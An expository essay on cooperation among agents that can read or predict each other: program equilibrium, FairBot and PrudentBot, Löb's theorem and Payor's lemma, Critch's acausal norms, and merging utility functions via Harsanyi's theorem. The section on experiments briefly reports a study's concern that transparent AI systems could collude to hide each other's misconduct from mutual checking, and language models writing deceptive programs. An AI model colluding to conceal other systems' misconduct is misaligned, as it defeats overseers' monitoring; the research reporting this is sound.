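Game theorists have studied an idealised version of this situation, in which each agent is a computer program that can read the other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program to act for them. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects, both programs cooperate. A player who submitted anything else would face defection, and so could get at most the payoff for mutual defection. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching to another program.

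A and B can submit identical program texts even though they have different jobs, because a program can check which player it is acting for. Their program might have A build libraries and B plant forests if the two texts match, and have each serve its own values if they don't. If B instead submitted a program that always builds libraries, A's program would plant forests, and B would get 10 libraries instead of 30.

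Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to hold it down. A can secure 10 forests whatever B does, and B can secure 10 libraries. The even trade is therefore an equilibrium, and so are the deal with 21 forests and 33 libraries and the outcome with no trade. When B has 20 units of land, all three of the deals compared earlier are equilibria. Players that can read each other's code can keep a deal without a court to enforce it, but they still have to choose which deal to make.

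Comparing texts is also a fragile way to recognise a partner, since one extra space prevents cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Looser text matching can be exploited. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you", so a program could include the string and defect anyway.

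A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two of these programs always cooperate with each other. Each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so there are 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates, and every level above it copies that result. A partner that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this kind treat two opponents alike if they act alike, even if their code differs.

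### Cooperation based on proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless simulation by having programs search for proofs about each other. Their "FairBot" cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

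What two FairBots do against each other is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems they could either both cooperate or both find no proof and defect. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb determines which happens. Löb's theorem states that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove □x → x, then it can prove x itself. Here □x means "there is a proof of x", so □x → x means that x is true if it is provable.

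Let a be the statement that A's FairBot builds libraries, and b the statement that B's FairBot plants forests. Each program is written to cooperate if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so □b → a and □a → b. A proof that both cooperate would also prove that each one does, so both would cooperate. In symbols, □(a and b) → (a and b). Since this conditional is provable, Löb's theorem implies that "a and b" is provable. Both programs find the proof, so both cooperate.

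The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose each program cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect. A proof that both defect would then make both defect, so by the same theorem such a proof exists, and both defect. These programs get 10 each, while the earlier ones get 30 each, even though the two kinds sound almost equally friendly.

The appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that FairBots also form a program equilibrium. If B replaced its FairBot, it could get A's libraries only by provably planting forests, so it could never get more than the 30 it already has. Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can cooperate even if people write them in different programming languages or give them somewhat different systems of logic. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) stress that such agents can cooperate without prior coordination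 to make them identical or nearly identical.

Barasz and colleagues note that in more complicated games, programs like FairBot face a bargaining problem they have no way to resolve. Suppose B has 20 units of land. A's program looks for a proof that B will plant forests on at least 14 of them, and B's program will agree to at most 10. They make no deal, even though each program can read the other perfectly.

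### Payor's lemma

James Payor found Löb's theorem unsatisfying as a model of how agents choose. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, whereas a person deciding whether to help usually asks what would happen if they did. Payor instead proposed an agent that cooperates if it can prove that its opponents would cooperate if it did.

Let x be the statement that A and B both cooperate. Suppose each cooperates if it can prove that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. In symbols, the programs guarantee that □(□x → x) → x. Payor's lemma states that if this guarantee is provable, so is x. Andrew Critch gives the proof in both symbols and words in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), where he reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The proof has six lines, each of which is provable:

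1. **x → (□x → x).** If A and B both cooperate, then they cooperate if there is a proof that they do. This is true by logic alone, because a true statement remains true under any added condition.
2. **□x → □(□x → x).** If there is a proof that they cooperate, there is also a proof that they are trustworthy. Anyone with a proof of x can add line 1 to it and derive □x → x.
3. **□(□x → x) → x.** If there is a proof that they are trustworthy, they cooperate. This is the assumption about how the programs work.
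4. **□x → x.** They are trustworthy. By line 2, a proof of x leads to a proof of trustworthiness, and by line 3, that makes them cooperate.
5. **□(□x → x).** There is a proof that they are trustworthy, because the first four lines are that proof.
6. **x.** They cooperate. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

A never has to work out what B thinks about what A thinks about B. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch uses the lemma to show that three agents will all cooperate if each one cooperates once it verifies that the whole group is trustworthy in this sense. He estimates that the argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 if Löb's theorem has to be proved first.

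A comment on the same post shows that nobody can exploit an agent that follows Payor's rule. If A cooperates, it must have proved that B cooperates if A provably cooperates. A's cooperation is provable, since anyone can repeat A's search and find the same proof, so B cooperates too.

These results assume unrealistic powers of reasoning. Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) points out that □ allows proofs of any length, while real agents have limited time to reason about each other. Some versions of FairBot and Löb's theorem limit the length of proofs, but the limit has to be large, and searching for a proof could take impossibly long.

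In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Abram Demski argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem works poorly when agents are uncertain, as real agents are. An agent can be confident that its beliefs about x are accurate and still think x unlikely, so the theorem has no obvious equivalent for probabilities. General decision procedures that rely on the theorem can also fail when one agent uses a slightly stronger system of logic than the other, even if both think the two systems are almost certainly sound. Demski expects Payor's lemma to be easier to adapt, but he hasn't found a satisfactory decision procedure based on it.

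### Conditional help and shared values

The table compares FairBot with an agent that cooperates because it shares its partner's values. It shows what A builds when B runs various programs. The last column is for an A that values forests and libraries equally. The others are for an A that wants only forests, so it builds libraries only for the sake of a trade.

| B's program | A runs CliqueBot | A runs FairBot | A runs PrudentBot | A values both equally |
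|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as A's | libraries | libraries | libraries | libraries |
| The same as A's, but written differently | forests | libraries | libraries | libraries |
| Always plants forests | forests | libraries | forests | libraries |
| Always builds libraries | forests | forests | forests | libraries |

If A values libraries and forests equally, it builds libraries whatever B does, because 30 libraries are worth more to it than 10 forests. Even a B that only builds libraries can't exploit A, because A would value the resulting 40 libraries and no forests at 40, compared with 20 if it had planted forests. FairBot, however, stops building libraries when B always defects, because there is no proof that B will plant forests.

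FairBot builds libraries even for a partner that plants forests unconditionally. By the earlier definition this isn't a bargain, since B would have planted the forests anyway. Barasz and colleagues regard it as a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. A partner that would help anybody fails the second test. For this test, PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger system of logic than Peano arithmetic. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, it has to rule out a faulty proof in Peano arithmetic that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

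The second test checks whether the partner would have cooperated without getting anything back, which addresses the problem Ord calls counterfactual trust. Barasz and colleagues also prove that a program of the logical type they study needs some test of this kind if it is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator. Both opponents provably cooperate with the program, so it can tell them apart only by checking how they would treat another agent.

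They defend PrudentBot with the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put the person in hospital, but it didn't. In terms of payoffs, it acted as an unconditional cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma, yet nobody would infect their friends in return. They add in a footnote that one might negotiate with the virus if it could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, and that the situation would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma if the person cared about viruses about as much as about healthy friends. In the second case, a bargain would be unnecessary.

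Two FairBots are therefore parties to a bargain in most respects. They have different values, both gain, and each does its part only because it can prove that the other will. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts in much the same way, with each party committed to honouring the contract if the other is too. But neither FairBot makes or accepts an offer. Schelling's tacit bargainers at least watched and responded to each other's actions, while each FairBot acts only once. Tennenholtz says that program equilibrium gives a precise meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", and one could regard each FairBot's code as a standing offer on those terms.

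In acausal trade, distant agents have to work out each other's "program" without receiving it. When two people instead submit programs that read each other, each person's choice of program affects what the other program does, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to submit FairBot. The theorems show how mutual prediction could lead to cooperation once each agent has an accurate description of the other, but not that distant agents could get such a description.

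### Experiments with transparent agents

Several recent studies examine agents that know something about each other's decision procedures. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof software Lean to check results about proof-based programs, including a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs. They also studied partial transparency, where each program receives a set of probabilities for what its opponent's program might be, ranging from certainty to no information. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs became more common. The paper treats this as a danger, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and systems that cooperated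 too well could hide each other's misconduct.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with strategies written in plain English, which a language model applies. One player, the dictator, reads the strategy that the other player would follow as dictator, then either shares an endowment of 60 equally or keeps it all. Because each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a player gains about five times as much from being shared with once as it loses by sharing once. In a tournament of nine strategies, all seven conditional ones kept everything when matched with "Selfish", which never shares, and Selfish came last. "Generous", which always shares, came second to last. "Mirror", which shares with exactly those who would share with it, won. Two Mirrors could consistently either share with each other or keep everything, and the language model had them share. Löb's theorem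 settles the equivalent question for FairBots, but here the outcome depends on how the language model interprets the strategies.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read each other's code. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others deceptive. Transparency therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, because an agent that knows others will read its code can write it to mislead them.

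Explicit deals currently seem to get language models to cooperate more reliably than leaving them to reason about each other. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports on games between six models, with scores scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The average score was 0.072 when the models simply played. It rose to 0.695 when they could delegate their choices to a mediator, and to 0.801 when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on actions. Neither arrangement requires the models to care about one another. The models couldn't read each other's code, so the 0.072 score doesn't show what transparent models would do. In a related study, models cooperated more when told that their partner tended to make similar decisions. But arbitrary similarity scores had about the same effect as scores from a meaningful comparison, so the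 models weren't tracking real similarity very well.

### From trades to norms

Critch thinks that people who write about acausal trade focus too much on deals between two parties. His essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) begins with the usual story, in which humanity and an alien civilisation simulate each other. They discover that one cares about animals and the other about beautiful paperclips, and each starts producing what the other wants.

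Critch objects to this story on three grounds. First, simulation is an inefficient way to reach agreement, because each side would have to simulate the other simulating it. An argument about both sides can avoid this regress, as Payor's lemma does. Second, dealing with one partner at a time is inefficient when a civilisation could produce something that many others value and be rewarded by all of them. Third, civilisations can agree on norms as well as exchange goods. For example, they can refuse certain trades, which gives each of them some influence over what the rest will tolerate.

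The second point means that the predictions can be less accurate. Suppose a hundred distant agents value A's libraries, and each will plant 30 forests if it predicts that A builds them. A then needs e(2c − 1) to be more than 1/300 for each agent, instead of 1/3, so A can benefit even if each agent predicts A's behaviour only slightly better than chance.

Critch suggests that moral philosophy, and to some extent theology, already resembles the search for such norms. A person considers whether everyone who reflected on a norm in the same way would support it, and supports it if so. Critch claims that this reasoning, though it sounds circular, can end without a regress, just as the proof of Payor's lemma does. The comparison is suggestive, but the third line of that proof is a guarantee about how the programs work, and nobody has shown that philosophers or civilisations reliably act on such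 arguments. Critch himself doesn't think the norms are compelling enough that people or AI systems would automatically follow them.

Critch expects many of the norms to concern respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. He means norms like "get my consent before entering my home" rather than "copy this season's fashions". In reply to a reader, he explains that anyone can notice a boundary, so someone who reflects on a norm about it can easily imagine many others doing the same, which makes the norm a focal point. Civilisations might likewise agree to ask for consent before visiting one another. When Wei Dai asked why they wouldn't merge their utility functions instead, Critch replied that they would need norms about boundaries to do that too.

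### Alien norms and the limits of prediction

Critics of the essay accept that human morality may somewhat resemble the norms among distant civilisations, but they expect human moral philosophy to reflect human biology and history. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals because of some fact about their circumstances that humans don't know. There would then be a norm against spirals that human moral philosophy would not uncover.

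The essay partly answers this. Every civilisation has to discover the norms for itself, so each has reason to want norms that others can discover in time, and to be patient with those still working them out. A norm against spirals would be a poor candidate. This is a reason to expect that humans won't be punished for breaking norms they couldn't have known about, and a weaker reason to expect that the norms they can discover will be familiar.

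Sound reasoning might also support more than one set of norms. In Glass's tournament, the strategy "Cooperation coalition" refused to share with Generous, which shared with everyone, because doing so rewards exploiters. "Chivalry" treated each player as that player would treat someone like Generous. Glass finds that either norm can keep cooperation stable among conditional strategies, but each punishes behaviour the other requires, and the two strategies took everything from each other when they met. Civilisations that reached different norms through reasoning could end up in the same kind of conflict, even if each norm was self-supporting.

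Another objection is that powerful agents, who have little to fear from others, have less reason to accept norms for the sake of good treatment. A reader asked, for example, why aliens would need humanity's consent to visit Earth when humans have so little to offer in return. It also isn't clear who counts as a member of the society that sets the norms. Humans might be too primitive to count, or their treatment of animals might already mark them as defectors. Gauthier's theory faces the same difficulty with those who have nothing to bargain with.

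Other critics doubt that agents could predict one another well enough. Searching for proofs takes too long in practice, and nobody knows how to extend the results about FairBots far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. One commenter suspects that trade with arbitrary partners would require perfect simulations of them. Critch answers that agents need only broad arguments about what many others would accept, and that people have long produced rough versions of these. Another reader compares this to predicting people's behavior from facts about governments, culture and the economy, without simulating each person.

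This reply is more persuasive for norms than for trades. A doesn't have to know how any particular civilisation thinks to guess that most would object to invasion. But their conduct must also depend on what A does. If they would leave A alone, or attack it, whether or not it respected boundaries, even accurate general knowledge of their values gives A no reason of this kind to respect boundaries.

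### The same norm reached by separate arguments

Suppose A and B, without any contact, each conclude by argument that nobody should enter another's island without permission. They may not have converged on a value. A might still want only forests and accept the norm because it expects others to predict its conduct and reward it. B might think trespassing is wrong whatever anyone else does. If both learned that no other agent could predict them, A would have no reason to spare a weaker neighbour's island, while B would continue to ask permission.

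Critch deliberately leaves open whether these norms are final or instrumental values. He expects some agents to uphold a popular norm for its own sake and others for what it gets them. He also says that evolution and discussion can turn an instrumental value into a final one. If that happened to A, as in the case where it grew fond of libraries, A and B would share a final value that A had acquired through something close to a bargain.

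Still, A and B both believe from the start that reflective agents would support the norm, and neither adopted that belief to get anything from the other. As with Gauthier's agents, their beliefs about which norm is acceptable converge, but A's compliance depends on what it expects in return.

An agent that follows a norm because others would accept it, but wants nothing in return, is harder to classify. A contractualist, for example, may think a norm is right because no reasonable agent could reject it. Such an agent has to predict what others would say, as A does, but would follow the norm even with those who could never find out or respond. If it also values following the norm for its own sake, it has converged with B, even though its argument for the norm is entirely about agreement.

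## Bargains that create a single shared utility function

A trade leaves A and B with their original values, so A, which wants only forests, stops building libraries if B stops planting trees. If each agent can rewrite its own utility function, each could instead agree to adopt F + L on condition that the other does too. With 10 units of land each, they produce 30 forests and 30 libraries, as before. But A would now keep building libraries if B disappeared, and B would lose by switching to libraries. A and B now behave like agents with shared values on every test that separated such agents from traders.

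A merged utility function is one that agents with different values agree to pursue together. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, suggested that AI systems might prefer merging to trading. He began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners must then make sure that the people running the new company serve their interests. Two AI systems could avoid that problem too by building a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, checking it once during construction, and giving it everything they own. Agents that can rewrite themselves could get the same result by each adopting the combined function.

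They would need a way to verify the change, because rewriting is itself a prisoner's dilemma. If B adopts F + L and A secretly keeps F, B plants 30 forests and A adds 10 of its own, so A gets 40 forests instead of 30. The temptation to cheat arises only at the moment of the merger. Once A has really adopted F + L, it has no wish to go back, because turning its land over to forests would lower F + L from 60 to 40. Dai thought a trusted third party could help with verification, but that the merging might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

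### Harsanyi's theorem

The main reason to expect a merged function to be a weighted sum is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, was asking how to judge what is good for a society, but the mathematics applies equally to a group of bargainers. It needs three assumptions:

1. Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
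2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The axioms require an agent to be able to rank all prospects consistently. Mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two others must not change which of them the agent prefers, and no outcome can be so good or bad that it outweighs every difference in probability. An agent that meets these conditions acts as though it maximised the expected value of a utility function. Mongin (1994) states the conclusion compactly: the group's utility function must have the form

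u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b,

where each member's utility has a fixed weight and b is a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people dividing fruit, and similar reasoning works for A and B. Let U(F, L) be the group's utility from F forests and L libraries, and set U(0, 0) to zero. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads produces 30 forests and 30 libraries, and tails leaves all the land empty. In the second, heads produces 30 forests and no libraries, and tails produces 30 libraries and no forests. A has an even chance of 30 forests either way, and B has an even chance of 30 libraries. Since neither minds which toss they get, the group must be indifferent too:

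½U(30, 30) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(30, 0) + ½U(0, 30).

It follows that U(30, 30) = U(30, 0) + U(0, 30). The group gets no bonus for having forests and libraries together. The same argument works for any other numbers.

A's utility is F, so A is indifferent between 15 forests for certain and an even chance of 30 or none. If there are no libraries in either case, B is indifferent too. The group must therefore value 15 forests exactly half as much as 30. Repeating this argument for other numbers and for libraries shows that the group's utility must be aF + bL for some weights a and b.

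This proof assumes that all the landscapes in the coin tosses are possible. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption without stating it. Later writers proved the theorem without it, though more than one set of weights may then fit the group's preferences. The third assumption doesn't guarantee positive weights. A group that maximised −F − L would satisfy it while wanting to destroy everything its members value. Every weight must be positive under the stronger version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, which also requires the group to prefer a prospect that is better for someone and no worse for anyone.

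The theorem rules out some attractive ways of combining values. Suppose A and B want a balanced landscape, so they build an agent that maximises the expected value of F × L. The agent must choose between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of 40 forests or 40 libraries, and the second gives an even chance of 30 of each or nothing. A expects 20 forests from the first and 15 from the second, and B expects the same numbers of libraries, so both prefer the first. The agent chooses the second because its expected product is 450, compared with zero for the first. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on how an AI system might combine many people's preferences, objects to adding a term for equality to the combined function because the system could then choose something that everyone affected would reject.

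Nash's solution also uses a product but avoids this mistake, because it multiplies the parties' expected gains to select a deal. The agent in the example instead calculates a product for each possible landscape and then averages the products.

Some critics reject the second assumption. Suppose two people have equal claims to a medicine that only one can have. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them, but under expected utility theory, a toss between two outcomes can't be better than both. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's argument for this reason. The objection also matters for bargainers, since a coin toss may be the only deal both would accept.

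### The weights in the 20-unit deal

The theorem leaves the weights open, but one can recover them from the deal Nash's solution selects when B has 20 units of land and A has 10. In that deal A gains 40, three times B's 13⅓, so the merged function is F + 3L, in which a library counts as much as three forests.

The weight of 3 comes from the amount of land each agent has and what each could do alone, not from B enjoying a library three times as much as A enjoys a forest. Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem involves comparisons between people. John Broome thought it presupposed them, and Richard Jeffrey thought they followed from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi, who held that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. On their account, the weights convert each person's scale into the group's, and the mathematics doesn't require the weights to measure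 how well off anyone is. This suits bargainers, who can agree on an exchange rate without agreeing on whose satisfaction is greater.

But the weights don't fully describe the deal. An agent that maximises F + 3L builds libraries on A's land, where a unit is worth 1 as forest and 9 as libraries. On B's land, a unit yields three forests or one library and is worth 3 either way, so the agent is indifferent to how B's land is divided between them.

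| Use of B's 20 units | Forests | Libraries | F + 3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forest | 60 | 30 | 150 |
| Nash's solution | 50 | 33⅓ | 150 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution | 42 | 36 | 150 |
| Plot for plot | 30 | 40 | 150 |
| All libraries | 0 | 50 | 150 |

All three deals from the earlier comparison lie on this edge of the feasible set, so they imply the same weights. An outcome with no forests also lies on this edge, and it is worse for A than having no deal, so A would be foolish to give up its land in return for a promise to maximise F + 3L.

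Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem. If a library counts as 2.9 forests, the merged agent plants all of B's land, and if it counts as 3.1, the agent plants none. No weights make Nash's deal the only optimal choice. A small surprise can have the same effect. If B's soil turns out to yield 3.01 forests per unit, an agent with the function F + 3L plants trees everywhere, but if the yield is 2.99, it builds only libraries.

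This happens because B's plots are all alike. Suppose instead that they varied steadily, from plots that could grow five forests in place of a library to plots that could grow only one. An agent that valued a library as much as three forests would plant every plot that could grow more than three and build libraries on the rest. The weights would then determine how nearly every plot is used.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a more extreme case a few weeks after Dai proposed mergers. One AI system gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. Each gets 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and both fail if they split the universe equally or ruin it in a war. A system that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even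 if only slightly. If the two systems knew beforehand which goal that was, the one with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept an even chance of each goal, but no weighted sum ranks that lottery above both of the outcomes in it.

One solution is to hold the lottery before the merger. In the 20-unit case, A and B could agree that the merged agent will value a library at slightly less than three forests with probability 5/6, and at slightly more with probability 1/6. It would produce 60 forests and 30 libraries in the first case and 50 libraries in the second. The average is 50 forests and 33⅓ libraries, which is Nash's deal. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* proposes a general procedure of this kind. Another replies that the coin would determine the outcome, and that the resulting agent wouldn't embody the parties' joint preferences.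 The reply is right about the agent's preferences, since after the toss the agent places no value on the terms A and B negotiated. But in expectation, the procedure still gives both of them what they agreed to.

A and B could also specify how many of B's plots should be forest. A merged agent with the function F + 3L would not object, because it values all the divisions equally. With either solution, the shared utility function leaves out part of the bargain, which A and B have to settle separately.

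### When the parties have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree about probabilities. Dai also gave an example in which they don't. Two AI systems find a safe with a combination lock and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 2.7. If they merge into one system that averages their beliefs, each guess gets a probability of 45%. A try is then worth only 1.35, so the merged system leaves the safe alone. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

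Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what an efficient joint policy looks like in such cases. In their main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green cake to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

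A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. If it maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities after seeing the cake, it gives everything to Bob when Alice's weight is below one third and everything to Alice when her weight is above two thirds. Between those values, it always cuts the cake in half. To do better for both, the robot must give more weight to whoever predicted the colour correctly.

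The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose they have 10 units of land each and plan to merge with equal weights. A thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that a certain comet will appear next spring, and B thinks the probability is 0.2. The comet has no effect on trees or books. Let F₁ and L₁ be the forests and libraries that the merged agent produces if the comet appears, and F₂ and L₂ what it produces if it doesn't. A expects 0.8F₁ + 0.2F₂ forests, and B expects 0.2L₁ + 0.8L₂ libraries. Adding these and grouping the terms by what happens gives

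(0.8F₁ + 0.2L₁) + (0.2F₂ + 0.8L₂).

If the comet appears, only the first bracket is left to maximise, so the weights become 0.8 for forests and 0.2 for libraries. If it doesn't, the weights are reversed.

In general, an observation multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave it, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If A had also given a second event a probability of 0.8 and B had given it 0.2, A's weight after that event would be 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. An event that both thought equally likely leaves the rescaled weights unchanged. Critch and Russell prove that every efficient policy follows this pattern for some initial weights. Their proof starts from the parties' ability to choose between policies at random, which ensures that any efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities. Each expectation uses that party's own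 beliefs, so the policy doesn't average beliefs as the merged agent did in the case of the safe. When the parties share all their beliefs, the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

If the comet appears, a unit of A's land is worth 0.8 as forest and 0.6 as libraries, so the merged agent plants trees on all the land and produces 40 forests. Without the comet, it produces 40 libraries. Beforehand, each agent expects 0.8 × 40 = 32 of what it wants, compared with 30 from the even trade. Both are therefore willing to bet, although the bet produces only 40 forests or 40 libraries, while the even trade produces 60 in total. Someone who gave the comet a 50% chance would expect each agent to get 20. The agents both support the policy only because they disagree about the comet.

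Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption, because people usually have reason to reconsider when they learn that someone else is confident of the opposite. If A and B both settled on a probability of 0.5, they would no longer want the bet. The parties also have to accept the result. Once the comet appears, B gets no libraries, though it could have built 10 alone. A trading partner in that position would want to take back its land. B can't do that if it has handed its land to a new agent, and it won't if it has really adopted the shifting weights as its own standard.

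### What shifting weights reveal

An observer who saw only the merged agent could find the comet's effect very odd. The agent was going to build 30 libraries on A's land, but after the comet appears it plants trees there instead, even though the costs and yields haven't changed. An agent that had always valued forests and libraries equally would have no reason to do this. So when an agent changes how it trades off two goods after an event that has no bearing on either, this is evidence that it began as a bargain.

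Such evidence appears only if the parties had different values and different beliefs when they merged, events then favoured one side's predictions, and the resulting change in weights was large enough to affect what the agent does. If A had given the comet a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, the weights would have moved to 0.7 and 0.3. Libraries would still have been the better use of A's land, by 0.9 to 0.7, and the observer would have noticed nothing. An observer who arrived after the comet would also have little to go on, because they would see an agent with a strong and apparently stable preference for forests.

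Parties who differ only in their beliefs would never show this pattern. Suppose both agents valued forests and libraries equally from the start but disagreed about the comet. Their merged agent would still give more weight to A's predictions after the comet appeared. But both weights would apply to the same utility function, F + L, so a forest would count as much as a library throughout. The weights would then act as ordinary probabilities, and an observer would see an agent learning from experience. It would start with equal credence in A's and B's theories of the world and raise its credence in A's theory to 0.8 after seeing the comet.

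When parties share beliefs and differ only in their values, their bargain leaves no trace of this kind either, because the merged agent has fixed weights and behaves like an agent that always had those weights.

Even a clear shift doesn't prove that there was a bargain. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a later paper by Desai, Critch and Russell, proves a version of the theorem and points out that the joint agent acts exactly like a single agent that is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. Each theory of the world comes with its own utility function, and evidence for the theory counts as evidence for the function. Someone who was unsure whether forests or libraries mattered more, and who took the comet as a sign in favour of forests, would behave the same way. So would someone who simply valued forests more in years with a comet.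 These are strange attitudes towards comets, which is why a bargain is usually the better explanation. Similar attitudes towards a philosophical discovery, for example, would be less strange. An agent that gave more weight to animals after learning that fish feel pain might be settling an old bet between its makers, or it might be changing its mind about how much animals matter.

### Why agents might not merge

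Merging would save agents the trouble of keeping a deal, so it may seem that all sufficiently capable agents would merge. Dai had this possibility in mind when he asked Critch why distant civilisations would rely on norms instead.

Critch thinks that merging itself requires norms about boundaries, because agreeing to merge leaves a civilisation vulnerable. The parties would have to decide whether to merge, how much of themselves to include and by what method. They might add their utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, or multiply them, as in Nash's solution. Critch cited Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that adding is more like having no boundary between the parties and multiplying is more like having one. In the 20-unit case, the sum F + 3L is as high with no forests as with 50, whereas the product of the gains falls to zero if A gains nothing.

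Critch also worried about agents that change themselves to exploit the merger. If A and B agreed simply to add their utility functions, A could first rewrite its own as 10F. A would rank every landscape as before, but the merged agent would maximise 10F + L and cover both islands with forests. In the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, the post's author replies to a similar worry that one can multiply the exaggerated function by a small number. The parties would still have to agree on the number. Nash's solution doesn't depend on the scale of either function, so it avoids the problem, but the parties would have to agree to use it.

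Critch argued that even a simple utility function for all civilisations would have to withstand opposition, because some civilisations might do better by merging with each other and resisting the rest. Anyone who proposed such a function would need to check every possible alliance.

These points show that a merger can't be the first agreement between two agents. A and B must first agree on a rule for choosing the weights, decide what counts as having no deal and arrange for someone to check the rewriting. They can't use the merged function for any of this because it doesn't exist yet. But Critch's answer leaves open whether civilisations would stop at norms. Companies also need contract law and accountants before they can merge, and many do merge. The answer also leaves open whether the prior norms must concern boundaries, though rules about consent and about who controls what are obvious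 candidates. Civilisations that merged completely would need norms only towards those that had stayed out.

### Whether a merged agent is party to a bargain

By the definition of convergence, A and B have not converged when they adopt F + L. Each took on the new values because of what the other would do in return, so they bargained over what to want. Once the change is complete, they have the same values and neither acts on condition that the other does, so they are no longer parties to the bargain that produced their shared values.

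This is even clearer if A and B build a third agent. It never held any other values and accepted nothing in exchange for the ones it has. It is like a child whose parents belong to different religions and agreed to raise the child in both. The parents' agreement explains what the child believes, but the child isn't a party to it and so can't break it.

The bargain may still affect how the merged agent behaves when circumstances change. Suppose A and B merge on F + 3L when B has 20 units of land, then a flood destroys half of B's land. Traders would probably renegotiate, and Nash's solution would now give them 30 forests and 30 libraries. The merged agent still values a library as much as three forests, so it is indifferent between that outcome and 40 libraries with no forests, even though B has lost the extra land that gave libraries their high weight. An observer who knew the history could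 explain the weight by B's former strength, but the agent would regard it as part of what it wants and would resist an offer to change it to 1.

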